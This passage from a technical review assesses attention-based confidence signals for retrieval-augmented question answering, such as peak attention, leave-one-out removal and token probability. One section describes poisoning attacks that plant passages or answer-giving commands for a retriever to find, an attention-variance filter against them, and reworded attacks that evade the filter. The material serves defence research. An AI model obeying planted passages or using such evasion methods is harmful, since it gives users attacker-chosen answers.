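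Aiersilan's HaluEval test is an exception because it pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, so differences in question difficulty can't raise a measure's score. But the model wrote neither answer, and its attention may differ between reading an answer and writing one.

Huang and colleagues' shuffles have the opposite limitation because they compare runs on the same question. The other measures' AUROCs can't show how well peak attention would work across different questions, because those measures combine different weights in different ways. Most of van Dijk's and RAUQ's tests also had no retrieved documents in the prompt. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) warns that the improvements reported for newer uncertainty methods do not carry over to prompts with retrieved text.

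### The measures side by side

The results below come from different models, datasets and definitions of a good answer, so they don't form a ranking.

| Measure | What goes into the score | Models and data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak attention (Huang and colleagues) | Largest attention to one document, averaged over all heads; no labels | Qwen2.5 7B; MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA | Accuracy 33.7% for the highest-peak order on MuSiQue, 28.6% for the original order; no AUROC |
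| Information flow (Xu and colleagues) | Contributions of context tokens, used to adjust the model's confidence | Answers based on retrieved text | Average AUROC 0.70; next best method 0.65 |
| Divergence from uniform (van Dijk) | Token concentration in each head, weighted by a classifier trained on marked answers | Three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters; four datasets, one with documents | AUROC 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA; best other method 0.71 (Mistral only) |
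| Expert heads (Wu, Qu and colleagues) | Attention of selected heads to gold documents; needs gold labels | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B; HotpotQA | Stronger and more frequent focus on gold documents in right answers; no AUROC |
| Attention per chunk (Geissler and colleagues) | Attention to each chunk in each head, weighted by a classifier trained on judged answers | Llama 3 8B; Natural Questions and twelve other datasets | Detects inconsistent answers with a chance of up to 77% |
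| First-layer entropy (Aiersilan) | Spread of attention over tokens, averaged over heads; no training | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B; HaluEval-QA | AUROC 0.87 to 0.94; trained classifiers on internal vectors at least 0.997 |
| RAUQ (Vazhentsev and colleagues) | Attention to the preceding token in selected heads, with token probabilities; no labels | Four models of 7 to 10 billion parameters; twelve datasets | Rejection ratio 0.41; answer probability 0.31 |
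| AttnComp (Luo and colleagues) | Total attention to the documents, after training on relevance labels | Llama 3.1 8B; HotpotQA | Correlation of 0.35 with F1; no AUROC |
| Document use (Jin and colleagues) | Attention weights on documents; no training | Answers based on retrieved text | Better ranking, placement and filtering of documents |

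## When concentrated attention goes with a wrong answer

Van Dijk suggested that wrong answers can have very concentrated attention because the model focuses on misleading tokens. If the same happens with whole documents, people who use peak attention as a confidence signal would miss wrong answers with high peaks, because they would check only the answers with low peaks by hand.

The model could concentrate its attention on one document and still get the Namibia question wrong in two ways. Suppose one of the ten documents is a web page that wrongly names Hage Geingob as the country's second president. The model might give that page most of its attention and repeat the source's error by answering "Geingob". Or it might attend mainly to document 3, which says that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, and make its own error by answering "Nujoma".

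### A planted passage draws attention

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, studied attacks in which someone plants a false passage where a retriever will find it, such as on a website or in a Wikipedia article. In one example, the question was how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer in the dataset is 5, but the planted passage twice gives the number as 3, and Llama 2 answered 3. Tokens such as "3", "of" and "6" in that passage drew more attention than many of the genuine passages in total.

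They measure this with a score that closely resembles peak attention. They average the attention weights over all heads and layers, then add up the weights that the answer's tokens give to a passage's $\alpha$ most attended tokens. This sum is $S_\alpha(d)$, and the normalized passage attention score (NPAS) turns it into a percentage of the total for all passages:

$$\mathrm{NPAS}(d)=100\times\frac{S_\alpha(d)}{\sum_{d'}S_\alpha(d')}$$

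Choudhary and colleagues computed each document's Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS) from its top 5 tokens, its top 10 or all of them. With all tokens included, the highest NPAS in a prompt is essentially peak attention divided by the documents' total attention. Huang and colleagues' rule therefore favors runs in which one document dominates the attention, while Choudhary and colleagues treat the same pattern as a sign of tampering.

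Without a planted passage, scores were nearly equal across positions, though slightly higher near the end of the prompt. A planted passage scored much higher wherever it stood, so positional bias can't explain the result. Length can't fully explain it either, because some planted passages were commands to give a certain answer to a certain question, and on news questions these were about as long as genuine passages. Others contained invented evidence and were twice as long, which probably raised their scores when all tokens counted toward the total.

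The researchers measure how unequal the scores are by their variance. With ten passages, the average score is always 10. If every passage scores 10, the variance is 0. If one scores 25 and the other nine share the remaining 75 equally, the variance is 25. The researchers set their alarm threshold at 26.2, the mean variance plus one standard deviation for Llama 2 on retrieved passages with nothing planted among them. A single dominant passage therefore sets off the alarm when it gets a little over a quarter of the documents' attention.

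For each successful attack, they compared the variance with and without the planted passage. It was higher with the planted passage in 78% of these pairs on average, where chance would be 50%. So for the same question, the run with more concentrated attention was usually the one with the attacker's answer. This is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found with shuffles, which keep the documents the same, whereas an attack adds a misleading one.

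### Removing the passage with the most attention

The attention-variance filter uses this finding to defend against planted passages. It first sorts the passages by attention to weaken the effect of position, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did, and then runs the model. If the variance is above the threshold, it removes the passage with the highest score and runs the model again. It repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the user thinks an attacker could have planted. In the main tests, this limit was one passage out of ten.

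The table gives results for 100 news questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, with passages from Google Search and all tokens included in the score. The planted passages contain invented evidence. Each cell gives the percentage without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing planted | Accuracy, one planted passage | Attacker's answer, one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 → 64.0 | 50.0 → 56.8 | 23.4 → 8.6 |
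| Llama 2 7B | 61.0 → 56.0 | 57.4 → 56.8 | 17.2 → 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 → 67.0 | 21.0 → 57.4 | 29.4 → 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 56.0 → 57.0 | 46.3 → 53.0 | 17.0 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 63.0 | 55.6 → 61.4 | 26.6 → 9.2 |

The filter cut the attacker's success rate by about half or more in every model. It worked for GPT-4o even with Mistral's attention weights, which were used because GPT-4o's are not public. Planted commands could do much more damage than invented evidence. When the prompt contained such a command, Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer to 88.2% of the questions without the filter and 5.0% with it. In tests on Mistral and Llama 2, the passage the filter removed was the planted one in 86% of successful attacks.

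Even when no passage had been planted, filtering out high attention peaks removed a genuine passage for about a quarter of the news questions in Mistral and Llama 2, and for 36% of the Natural Questions examples. Accuracy on the news questions fell by 4 to 8 points in four of the five models, which suggests that the right answer sometimes depended on the removed passage.

Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two genuine passages support the right answer. MuSiQue doesn't fit this assumption because it provides only one gold document for each reasoning step. If very few passages support the answer, they may attract high attention themselves, and the filter may remove them. On HotpotQA, for example, with no planted passages, a filter based on the top five tokens lowered Mistral's accuracy from 51% to 40% and Llama 2's from 36% to 27%, although the version that counts all tokens did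 not lower accuracy there. One would expect a single document to dominate attention when only one contains the answer, but not when several do.

A misleading source doesn't always produce a high peak. The researchers also wrote attacks that adjusted a planted passage's wording to keep the variance low. In tests with 20 questions per dataset, these attacks got past the filter 22% of the time on average and up to 35% in the worst case. The attacks needed full access to the model and up to five hours of computing per question. An easier way to lower the variance is to plant several passages that agree, because they split the attention. Websites that copy the same mistake from each other could have this effect without any attacker.

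### Distractors and false claims without an attacker

A planted passage is an extreme case because someone wrote it to produce a specific wrong answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied text that is merely irrelevant, using simple arithmetic problems with extra sentences that sound related but don't help. For example, a problem about having a cat and a dog came with a statement about the probability that the animals have certain weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, gave far more attention to the extra text when it answered incorrectly.

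This result came from one model on problems without retrieved documents, so it is weak evidence of how often a distractor would have the highest peak. But Lee and colleagues also found that misleading text can greatly lower scores on MuSiQue. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025, scored 87.3% without added text, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a misleading text that another model had written for the question. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3%. Lee and colleagues didn't measure attention in these tests, so it is unknown whether the misleading text had the highest peak.

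Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested models with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false. For 500 false claims, the researchers measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that goes to X, averaged over all heads and layers.

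In all ten models, this share was higher on average when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The average was 0.016 for correct answers and 0.022 for wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.038 and 0.071 in the largest Qwen 3.5 model tested. The difference was not significant in Llama 3.2 3B, where both averages rounded to 0.015. Longer claims can collect more attention, but the difference remained significant in the same nine models in a regression that controlled for claim length.

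The models answered no because they judged the claim false, when the question was whether the user believed it. When the researchers told the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims worded with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. So a model may attend strongly to a passage whether its answer relies on the passage or contradicts it, and the amount of attention doesn't show which. The false claims were part of the user's question, and a model may treat a retrieved document differently.

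The experiment in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to retrieval. The researchers traced how tokens influence one another inside Llama 3 8B and represented the result as a graph, with tokens as nodes and their influence as weighted links. This differs from attention because it also tracks information through the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. They gave the model both supporting and unhelpful passages for each of 667 MuSiQue questions, then divided the answer's tokens into those that match the retrieved text and those that don't.

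In wrong answers, the question's tokens were linked more strongly to answer content that matched the retrieved text, and less strongly to each other. The difference began in the first eight layers. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, in which the model picks text that resembles the question before it has interpreted the question. For example, a model might answer "Nujoma" because the word "president" appears next to the name. The problem is that the question guides the answer too little, not that the model relies on retrieved text, since MuSiQue's right answers are in the documents too.

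They also compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three multi-hop datasets. Influence was more concentrated in a single node of the graph for wrong answers than for right ones. This may not contradict Huang and colleagues, because a node is a token, not a document. A right answer to a two-hop question may draw evenly on many tokens, most of them in one document, which would still give that document a high peak. The model also reasoned in writing, unlike Huang and colleagues' model in the shuffling tests. Still, the result is further evidence against a general rule that concentration means correctness.

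### The right evidence and a wrong answer

A model can also attend to the right text and still get the answer wrong. The two most detailed studies of this concern vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so their results may not apply to models that read documents as text.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, gave vision-language models questions about images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The early layers attended mainly to the question, but the deeper layers focused on small regions of the image. In models from several families, the deeper layers gave the marked regions much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. The wrong answers included refusals, invented answers and partly right ones. In one example, the model saw the brand name "Logitech" and answered "nano receiver", probably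 because the two often occur together in its training text.

The researchers then darkened the parts of the image that got little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 points across eight models. Evidently, the models had attended to useful information without fully using it in their first answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested how well attention distinguishes the image regions marked as evidence from the rest of the image. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC was 0.69 when attention was averaged over all layers and 0.80 when it was averaged over only the deeper half. These scores don't measure how well attention predicts a correct answer. If text models behave similarly, leaving out the early layers would make peak attention better at identifying the right document, but peak attention might still be high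 when the answer is wrong.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, come closer to document question answering. They converted HotpotQA's text into page images and had four vision-language models read them. From the middle layers on, the evidence got clearly more attention than the other text, in almost the same pattern for wrong answers as for right ones. Attention to the evidence was slightly lower for wrong answers, most visibly in two related models. This gave some signal about correctness, but the difference was small compared with the one between evidence and other text.

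To test whether the models could make better use of the evidence, Zeng and colleagues printed it in a font 1.5 times as large and left everything else unchanged. On 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. The larger font corrected 219 of the 685 wrong answers and made 55 right answers wrong. The researchers conclude that using the evidence is a bigger obstacle than finding it. But larger letters are easier to read, and a model may attend to the right line without being able to read every word. That explanation doesn't apply to text models, which receive the exact tokens.

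*SelfElicit* (2025) reports that text models, too, attend more to the relevant evidence in the context while answering, whether or not the answer is correct. In one of its examples, a model failed to use a sentence dating the founding of the organization SAS to 1941, but gave the right year once the method highlighted that sentence. The reported attention pattern agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results and with Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that relevant documents received extra attention even in models that often answered wrongly.

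### Why the maximum can't separate these cases

The table below gives invented scores for cases that differ in whether the document with the most attention is the right one and whether its peak is high. Document A is the last-hop document, B is the other gold document and C is a distractor.

| Document with the most attention | High peak | Low peak |
|---|---|---|
| Right document (A) | A 0.50, B 0.15, C 0.10. The model probably uses the evidence, but may still pick the wrong name from it. | A 0.26, B 0.25, C 0.24. Other text competes with the evidence, and the answer could be right or wrong. |
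| Wrong document (C) | A 0.10, B 0.15, C 0.50. The answer probably comes from misleading text. | A 0.24, B 0.25, C 0.26. No document dominates, and the answer may be a guess. |

Both cells in the high-peak column have a peak of 0.50, but the peak is on the right document in one and on a misleading document in the other. Exchanging the scores of A and C changes which document has the highest score, but not the score itself. So no threshold on the peak can accept one case and reject the other, and no conversion from peaks to probabilities can give them different values. Dividing the peak by the documents' total attention gives 67% in both cases, and the variance of the scores is also the same.

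The calculation identifies which document has the peak, so a user could open that document and check whether it supports the answer. This check would catch a model that attends to document 3 and answers "Nujoma", but it would miss the false web page, because that page supports "Geingob". An automatic relevance score would have the same weakness. Choudhary and colleagues found that ranking models consistently give planted passages high relevance scores because the passages contain a clear answer to the question.

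### Ordinary retrieval without misleading sources

Defenders of peak attention can reply that misleading documents rarely dominate attention in ordinary retrieval. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the gold documents got more attention than a typical distractor even when the answer was wrong. In that setting, a high peak is more likely to fall on a helpful document, which fits the higher accuracy of the runs with the highest peaks.

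In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid one passage containing the answer (the gold passage) among distractors in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The distractors were either repeated filler sentences or Wikipedia passages on a related subject that did not contain the answer. In the 1% to 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads that were best at finding the gold passage, its attention score before softmax was 7 to 10 higher than the filler's and 2 to 3 higher than that of the related passages. Because softmax uses exponentials, a lead of 2 to 3 gives a gold token about 7 to 20 times the weight of a token in a related passage.

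Related distractors can greatly lower the peak even when the gold document still gets the most attention. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with raw scores of 9 for the gold document, 8 for a related distractor and 1 for an unrelated one. If each document counts as a single token, the gold document gets 97% of the attention among 100 unrelated distractors. If 10 of the distractors are related instead, it gets 21% and each related distractor gets about 8%. Accuracy also fell most steeply with the first few related distractors, so in this case a low peak would be a fair warning to a user who looks only at the peak.

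These measurements give only limited support for peak attention as a signal of correctness, because peak attention averages over all heads instead of a selected few. A document that gets more attention than the average related distractor may still get less than the strongest one, and a long prompt can contain hundreds of related distractors.

If misleading documents affect only a minority of questions, high attention peaks could go with correct answers on average but with wrong answers on those questions. Suppose a model answers 900 questions with ordinary documents, getting 60% of the 300 high-peak questions right and 30% of the 600 low-peak ones. On another 100 questions, each with a planted passage, its peaks are all high and its answers are all wrong. Overall, 45% of the high-peak answers are correct, compared with 30% of the others, so a high peak still predicts a better chance of a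 correct answer. But if the planted passages produce the highest peaks, the 100 answers with the highest peaks are all wrong, and a user who raised the threshold to be more careful would accept less accurate answers.

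## What removing documents or changing attention shows

Anyone who trusts an answer because one document has a high attention peak assumes that the answer depends on that document. But high peaks and correct answers could occur together without that dependence. A model that learned in training that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma might still attend strongly to document 3, because the name it is writing appears there. On familiar subjects, peaks would then be high and answers correct even if the documents made no difference to the answers.

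A head's output also depends on the value vectors it reads, so an attention weight of 0.6 on a value vector that barely affects the answer can matter less than a weight of 0.2 on one that strongly favours it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compared two ways of finding the heads that matter for retrieval, one based on attention alone and one that also counts how far a head's output pushes the model towards the answer. In most of the six models tested, the second was better at finding heads whose removal damaged the answers.

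Researchers can test whether an answer depends on something, such as the documents or the attention weights, only by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Distinguishing dependence from correlation matters in practice because a correlation that holds on one dataset can fail on the next. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that internal features with a causal role in a model's behaviour were the most robust predictors of correctness in experiments on symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. The advantage of these features appeared on inputs unlike those used to fit the predictor.

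In 2019, researchers working with small text classifiers disagreed over whether attention shows which words a model's prediction depends on. Jain and Wallace replaced a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and got almost the same predictions. They also found that attention agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, including the effect of leaving the word out. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. In 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither this nor removing a random weight changed the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that replacing weights by hand separates them from the rest of the model that computed them, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They also found that trained weights helped a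 simpler model that read each word in isolation, so the weights weren't arbitrary. But they accepted that attention agreed poorly with other measures of importance, which is the finding most relevant to peak attention.

### Taking away the first-hop document

Huang and colleagues tested whether models combine documents or guess by removing the first-hop document, which contains the fact for the first step of reasoning. In the Namibia question, this is document 7, which names Nujoma as the first president. They also asked the model the first-hop question without any documents, to see which of these facts it already knew. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in percent, before and after the removal, on questions where it did not know the removed fact.

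| Version | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Only | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Written reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Finetuned | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Finetuned + Bi | 70.9 → 37.7 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 64.9 → 61.7 |

Removing the first-hop document cut the finetuned model's accuracy on two-hop questions by nearly half, so many of its right answers depended on that document. Where the model had already learned the missing fact, accuracy fell only from 57.5% to 52.2%. But it still answered 36.2% of questions correctly when it had neither the document nor the learned fact. On questions with more than two hops, the removal made little difference, except when the model wrote out its reasoning on three-hop questions.

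The Answer Only row matters most for peak attention because all the reported gains from choosing the highest peak come from that version. After the removal, it kept four fifths of its accuracy on two-hop questions, so most of its right answers seem to need only the last-hop document and a plausible choice of name from it. A high peak in this version may indicate that the model found that document, but it is weak evidence that the model connected two documents.

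When the first-hop document was missing, the last-hop document's IC score (its share of the answer tokens' attention) changed little. For three-hop and four-hop questions, the scores of all the remaining documents barely changed. Huang and colleagues note that two-hop questions were the most affected, and these also lost the most accuracy.

A high peak doesn't show that the evidence is complete. If a retriever missed document 7, the model could still attend to document 3 just as strongly. The peak could even rise, because attention weights sum to 1. In the earlier example with three documents and two heads, document A had a peak of 0.35. Removing document B while keeping all the other raw scores the same increases the remaining weights in proportion, which raises A's peak to 0.42.

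The nearly unchanged scores are weaker evidence against peak attention as a signal of correctness. In the Answer Only version, the median peak is 0.5 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the finetuned model's average peaks differ by the same amount, a 28-point fall in accuracy would lower its overall average by only about 0.14, or roughly 7%, which is easy to miss in a layer-by-layer plot. The peak might still separate right answers from wrong ones when a document is missing, which could be tested by comparing the two groups' peaks after the removal.

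### Removing documents one at a time

A leave-one-out test removes each document in turn and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 7,384 HotpotQA questions with 20 chunks of text each, for a total of 147,680 removals. They recorded how much each removal lowered the probability of the reference (gold) answer and the share of exactly correct answers.

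They report changes in log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. If the model gives "Poh" a probability of 0.6 and then "amba" 0.9, the answer "Pohamba" has a probability of 0.54 and a log-likelihood of −0.62. Log-likelihood is measured in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72, and a fall of two divides it by about 7.4.

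In 5,288 of the questions, only one of the two supporting chunks contained the answer, and the other was a bridge that linked the question to it. Removing the answer-bearing chunk lowered the reference answer's log-likelihood by an average of 6.05 nats, equivalent to dividing its probability by more than 400. Removing the bridge lowered it by 0.16 nats, or about 15% of the probability, so the answer depended almost entirely on the chunk that contained it.

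This supports one assumption behind peak attention, that a single document can matter far more than the rest even when a question formally needs two. It is also consistent with the small loss in the Answer Only row. The finetuned Qwen model depended much more on the first-hop document, perhaps because MuSiQue excludes many questions with shortcuts.

Hoffer and colleagues then checked whether an attention-based score could identify the important chunks. Their system, INTRA, uses an encoder-decoder model and compares the decoder's attention queries with the tokens of every chunk. A chunk's score is the sum of each query's best match. The score is related to peak attention but differs from it because INTRA applies no softmax, so chunks don't compete for a fixed total, and because the researchers trained extra query tokens to find supporting chunks.

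| Chunk's rank by score | Share that are supporting chunks | Fall in log-likelihood when removed | Fall in exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 1.43 nats | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 40% | 0.80 nats | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 20% | 0.41 nats | 1.3 points |
| 4–5 | 8% | 0.13 nats | 0.1 points |
| 6–10 | 3% | 0.07 nats | −0.5 points |
| 11–20 | 1% | 0.04 nats | −0.1 points |

Within a question, the score distinguished chunks whose removal caused a loss of more than 0.5 nats from the rest fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. But it did not rank the important chunks correctly. When the system had retrieved both supporting chunks, the higher-scoring one was more important in only 47.3% of cases (interval 46.0 to 48.6), slightly below chance.

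Another result supports the same conclusion. Removing a supporting chunk led to a drop of 2.06 nats if it ranked first and 3.54 nats if it ranked between 11th and 20th. The researchers interpret this as the decoder relying less on supporting chunks with low ranks, but the larger drop implies that it relies on them more. If IC scores behave similarly, the document with the peak score will usually matter, but it won't reliably be the one that matters most.

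The same test would be practical to run on IC scores. Leave-one-out takes one run per document plus one with all the documents in place, as Cheng and colleagues point out. That is 21 runs for a MuSiQue question, about as many as Huang and colleagues used for their shuffles. Each run can also take less compute, because the model only has to score an existing answer. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) describes such a test for answers the model has already produced. It keeps the document labels fixed so that the effect of renumbering isn't mistaken for the effect of losing evidence.

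Leave-one-out tests can also mislead. If two web pages both report that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, removing either one may change nothing, although the answer depends on having at least one of them. Removing a document also shifts the position of others, which can be enough to change an answer. In a ten-document example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It cited two sources, but removing one of them had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This is a single question, and counting changed citations makes an effect easier to find. Still, one removal score is not conclusive evidence of which documents an answer needed.

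Attention can approximate these tests with much less computation if its heads are suitably weighted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn a weight for each head from the effects of removing text, after which their method needs no extra model runs. They report results comparable to those of methods that need far more computation, so attention evidently contains a good deal of information about what the answer depends on.

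### Comparing predictions with and without a passage

A fall in log-likelihood concerns one particular answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead compare all the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Let $P$ be this distribution with the full context and $Q$ the distribution without one sentence. Their method, ARC-JSD, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written with the entropy $H$:

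$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is in bits and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The method adds up the divergences over the answer's tokens, and the answer depends most on the sentence with the highest total.

Suppose each name is one token, and the model gives "Pohamba" a probability of 0.9 and "Nujoma" 0.1. Without the sentence about Pohamba's succession, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is 0.40 bits. If removing a distractor instead changes the original probabilities only to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is less than 0.001 bits.

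The researchers tested four models on three datasets, including MuSiQue, where the context averages 94 sentences. ARC-JSD found the annotated sentence more often than the earlier methods, by an average of about 10.7 points. It was up to three times as fast, though it still needs a run for every sentence removed.

ARC-JSD can also indicate that an answer depends on none of the supplied text. The researchers suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which could mean that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. A flagged answer may still be correct if the model remembered correctly. Peak attention has no obvious equivalent to this flag, since some document always has the highest score and a model can attend to text that doesn't affect its answer.

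An answer can depend strongly on a document and still be wrong. If a false web page changes the model's answer from "Pohamba" to "Geingob", removing the page changes the probabilities a great deal, so the page gets a high score. The divergence is symmetric in $P$ and $Q$, so it can't show whether a passage helped or misled the model. GPT-4.1 mini judged that, on average, up to 99.3% of answers matched the reference when the top sentence was the annotated one, but a user with a new question has no annotation to check against.

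### Raising and lowering attention

Removing a document takes away both its content and the attention it received. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, left the documents in place and changed the attention weights. They gave Google queries to Llama 3.2 3B, each with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and measured how much attention each head gave to that document.

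First they compared right answers with wrong ones, leaving out questions that the model couldn't answer from the relevant document alone. In the head with the highest score, the relevant document got 0.290 of the attention in right answers, compared with 0.125 for the strongest distractor. In wrong answers, the relevant document got 0.106 and the strongest distractor 0.202. So the peak in this head was lower in wrong answers and usually fell on a distractor. Huang and colleagues found a similar result in another model, though they averaged over all heads.

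In the heads that attended most to relevant documents, the researchers replaced the relevant document's share of attention, $\pi$, with $\pi^\tau$ and rescaled the other weights to keep the sum at 1. A share of 0.20 becomes 0.85 with $\tau=0.1$ and 0.09 with $\tau=1.5$.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, attention unchanged | 59% |
| Attention to the relevant document raised in 20 heads | up to 91.6% |
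| Attention to the relevant document lowered in 20 heads | down to 32.0% |
| Only the relevant document in the prompt | 84.7% |
| Only the 19 distractors in the prompt | 27.6% |

Lowering attention in 20 of the model's 672 heads reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the relevant document. This is strong evidence that attention in those heads affects whether the answer is right. Changing attention in up to 20 random heads had almost no effect, and the strongest increase in 600 heads lowered accuracy below its original level. Peak attention weights all 672 heads equally, so most of what it averages may have little to do with the answer.

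The experiment also relied on the researchers knowing which document to favour, which a user doesn't know. It shows that more attention to the right document can correct an answer. But peak attention is the attention on whichever document gets the most, and raising it could just as well strengthen a distractor's influence.

*DSAS* comes closer to testing this because it uses the model's own attention to choose which paragraphs to favour. Li and colleagues score each paragraph by the attention it gets from the question and the last prompt token, then multiply the raw attention scores by a factor between 0.7 and 1 that is higher for paragraphs that scored well. They also weaken the attention between favoured paragraphs and the others. Across seven models, the average F1 score rose by 0.9 to 4.2 points. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 30.5 to 35.0.

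If the model's attention mostly favoured the wrong paragraphs, strengthening its attention to the ones it already favours would normally lower scores. The gains therefore suggest that it favours useful paragraphs more often than not, at least on these datasets. Part of the improvement comes from a correction for paragraphs in the middle of the prompt. Without it, Qwen2.5 7B's average gain over all the test sets fell from 3.7 points to 2.0. Higher average scores also don't show which individual answers to trust.

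Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, changed the output probabilities instead of the attention. They collected questions that models answered correctly only when given the context, and trained a classifier to use each head's attention to identify the answer's tokens in that context. The classifier was right for more than 97% of tokens. Raising the probability of the tokens it picked improved F1 by an average of 8.95% in base models but only 1.91% in models trained to follow instructions. Attention therefore helped locate the answer, but this test can't show that attention caused the right answers.

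Zhu and colleagues also increased attention to the relevant document without needing labels for new questions. They used labelled examples to learn a fixed adjustment to each selected head's queries and keys, then applied it to the new questions. A moderate adjustment in 20 heads raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. Most of the attention the relevant document gained had previously gone to the tokens at the start of the prompt, not to the distractors.

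Making the adjustment more than three times as strong lowered accuracy to 45.8%. The head with the highest score still gave the relevant document 0.34 of its attention, up from 0.21 without any adjustment, but the strongest distractor now got about as much. A user who looked only at the peak in that head would have trusted these answers more, even though they were worse. Such a strong adjustment may also disrupt the model in other ways.

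## Other confidence signals, and what peak attention would have to add

Peak attention is worth computing only if it improves on two simpler confidence signals, which are the probabilities the model gives its tokens and how often it returns the same answer over, say, twenty runs. Anyone who can read the model's attention weights can also read its token probabilities, and counting repeated answers only requires running the model. Researchers have also tested both signals much more widely with retrieved documents.

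### Token probability and entropy

A model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, so a signal based on these probabilities needs no extra runs. In the earlier example, with 0.6 for "Poh" and 0.9 for "amba", the answer "Pohamba" had a probability of 0.54. Each further token lowers the product, which penalises long names. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the answer's $n$ tokens:

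$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

It is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and 1.36 in this case.

Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. If "Poh" and "Nuj" are the only candidates for the first token, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.20 nats.

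Both signals mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may give the right person most of the probability but split that probability between answers starting with "Hifikepunye" and "Pohamba", which makes a right answer look uncertain.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Sampling can reduce the wording problem. The model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, and the user compares the resulting answers. Suppose ten samples give "Pohamba" five times, "Hifikepunye Pohamba" twice and "Nujoma" three times. Semantic entropy counts the first two as one answer because they mean the same thing. If every sample counts equally, grouping them lowers the entropy from 1.03 nats for the three wordings to 0.61 for the two meanings.

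Another method, p(true), shows the model its own answer next to the sampled answers and asks whether its own answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the reply "True".

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested these signals with five retrieved passages per question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their six datasets.

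| Signal | Extra work | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | ten samples | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| p(true) | ten samples and a prompt with 20 examples | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage utility | a small trained model, run once per passage | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

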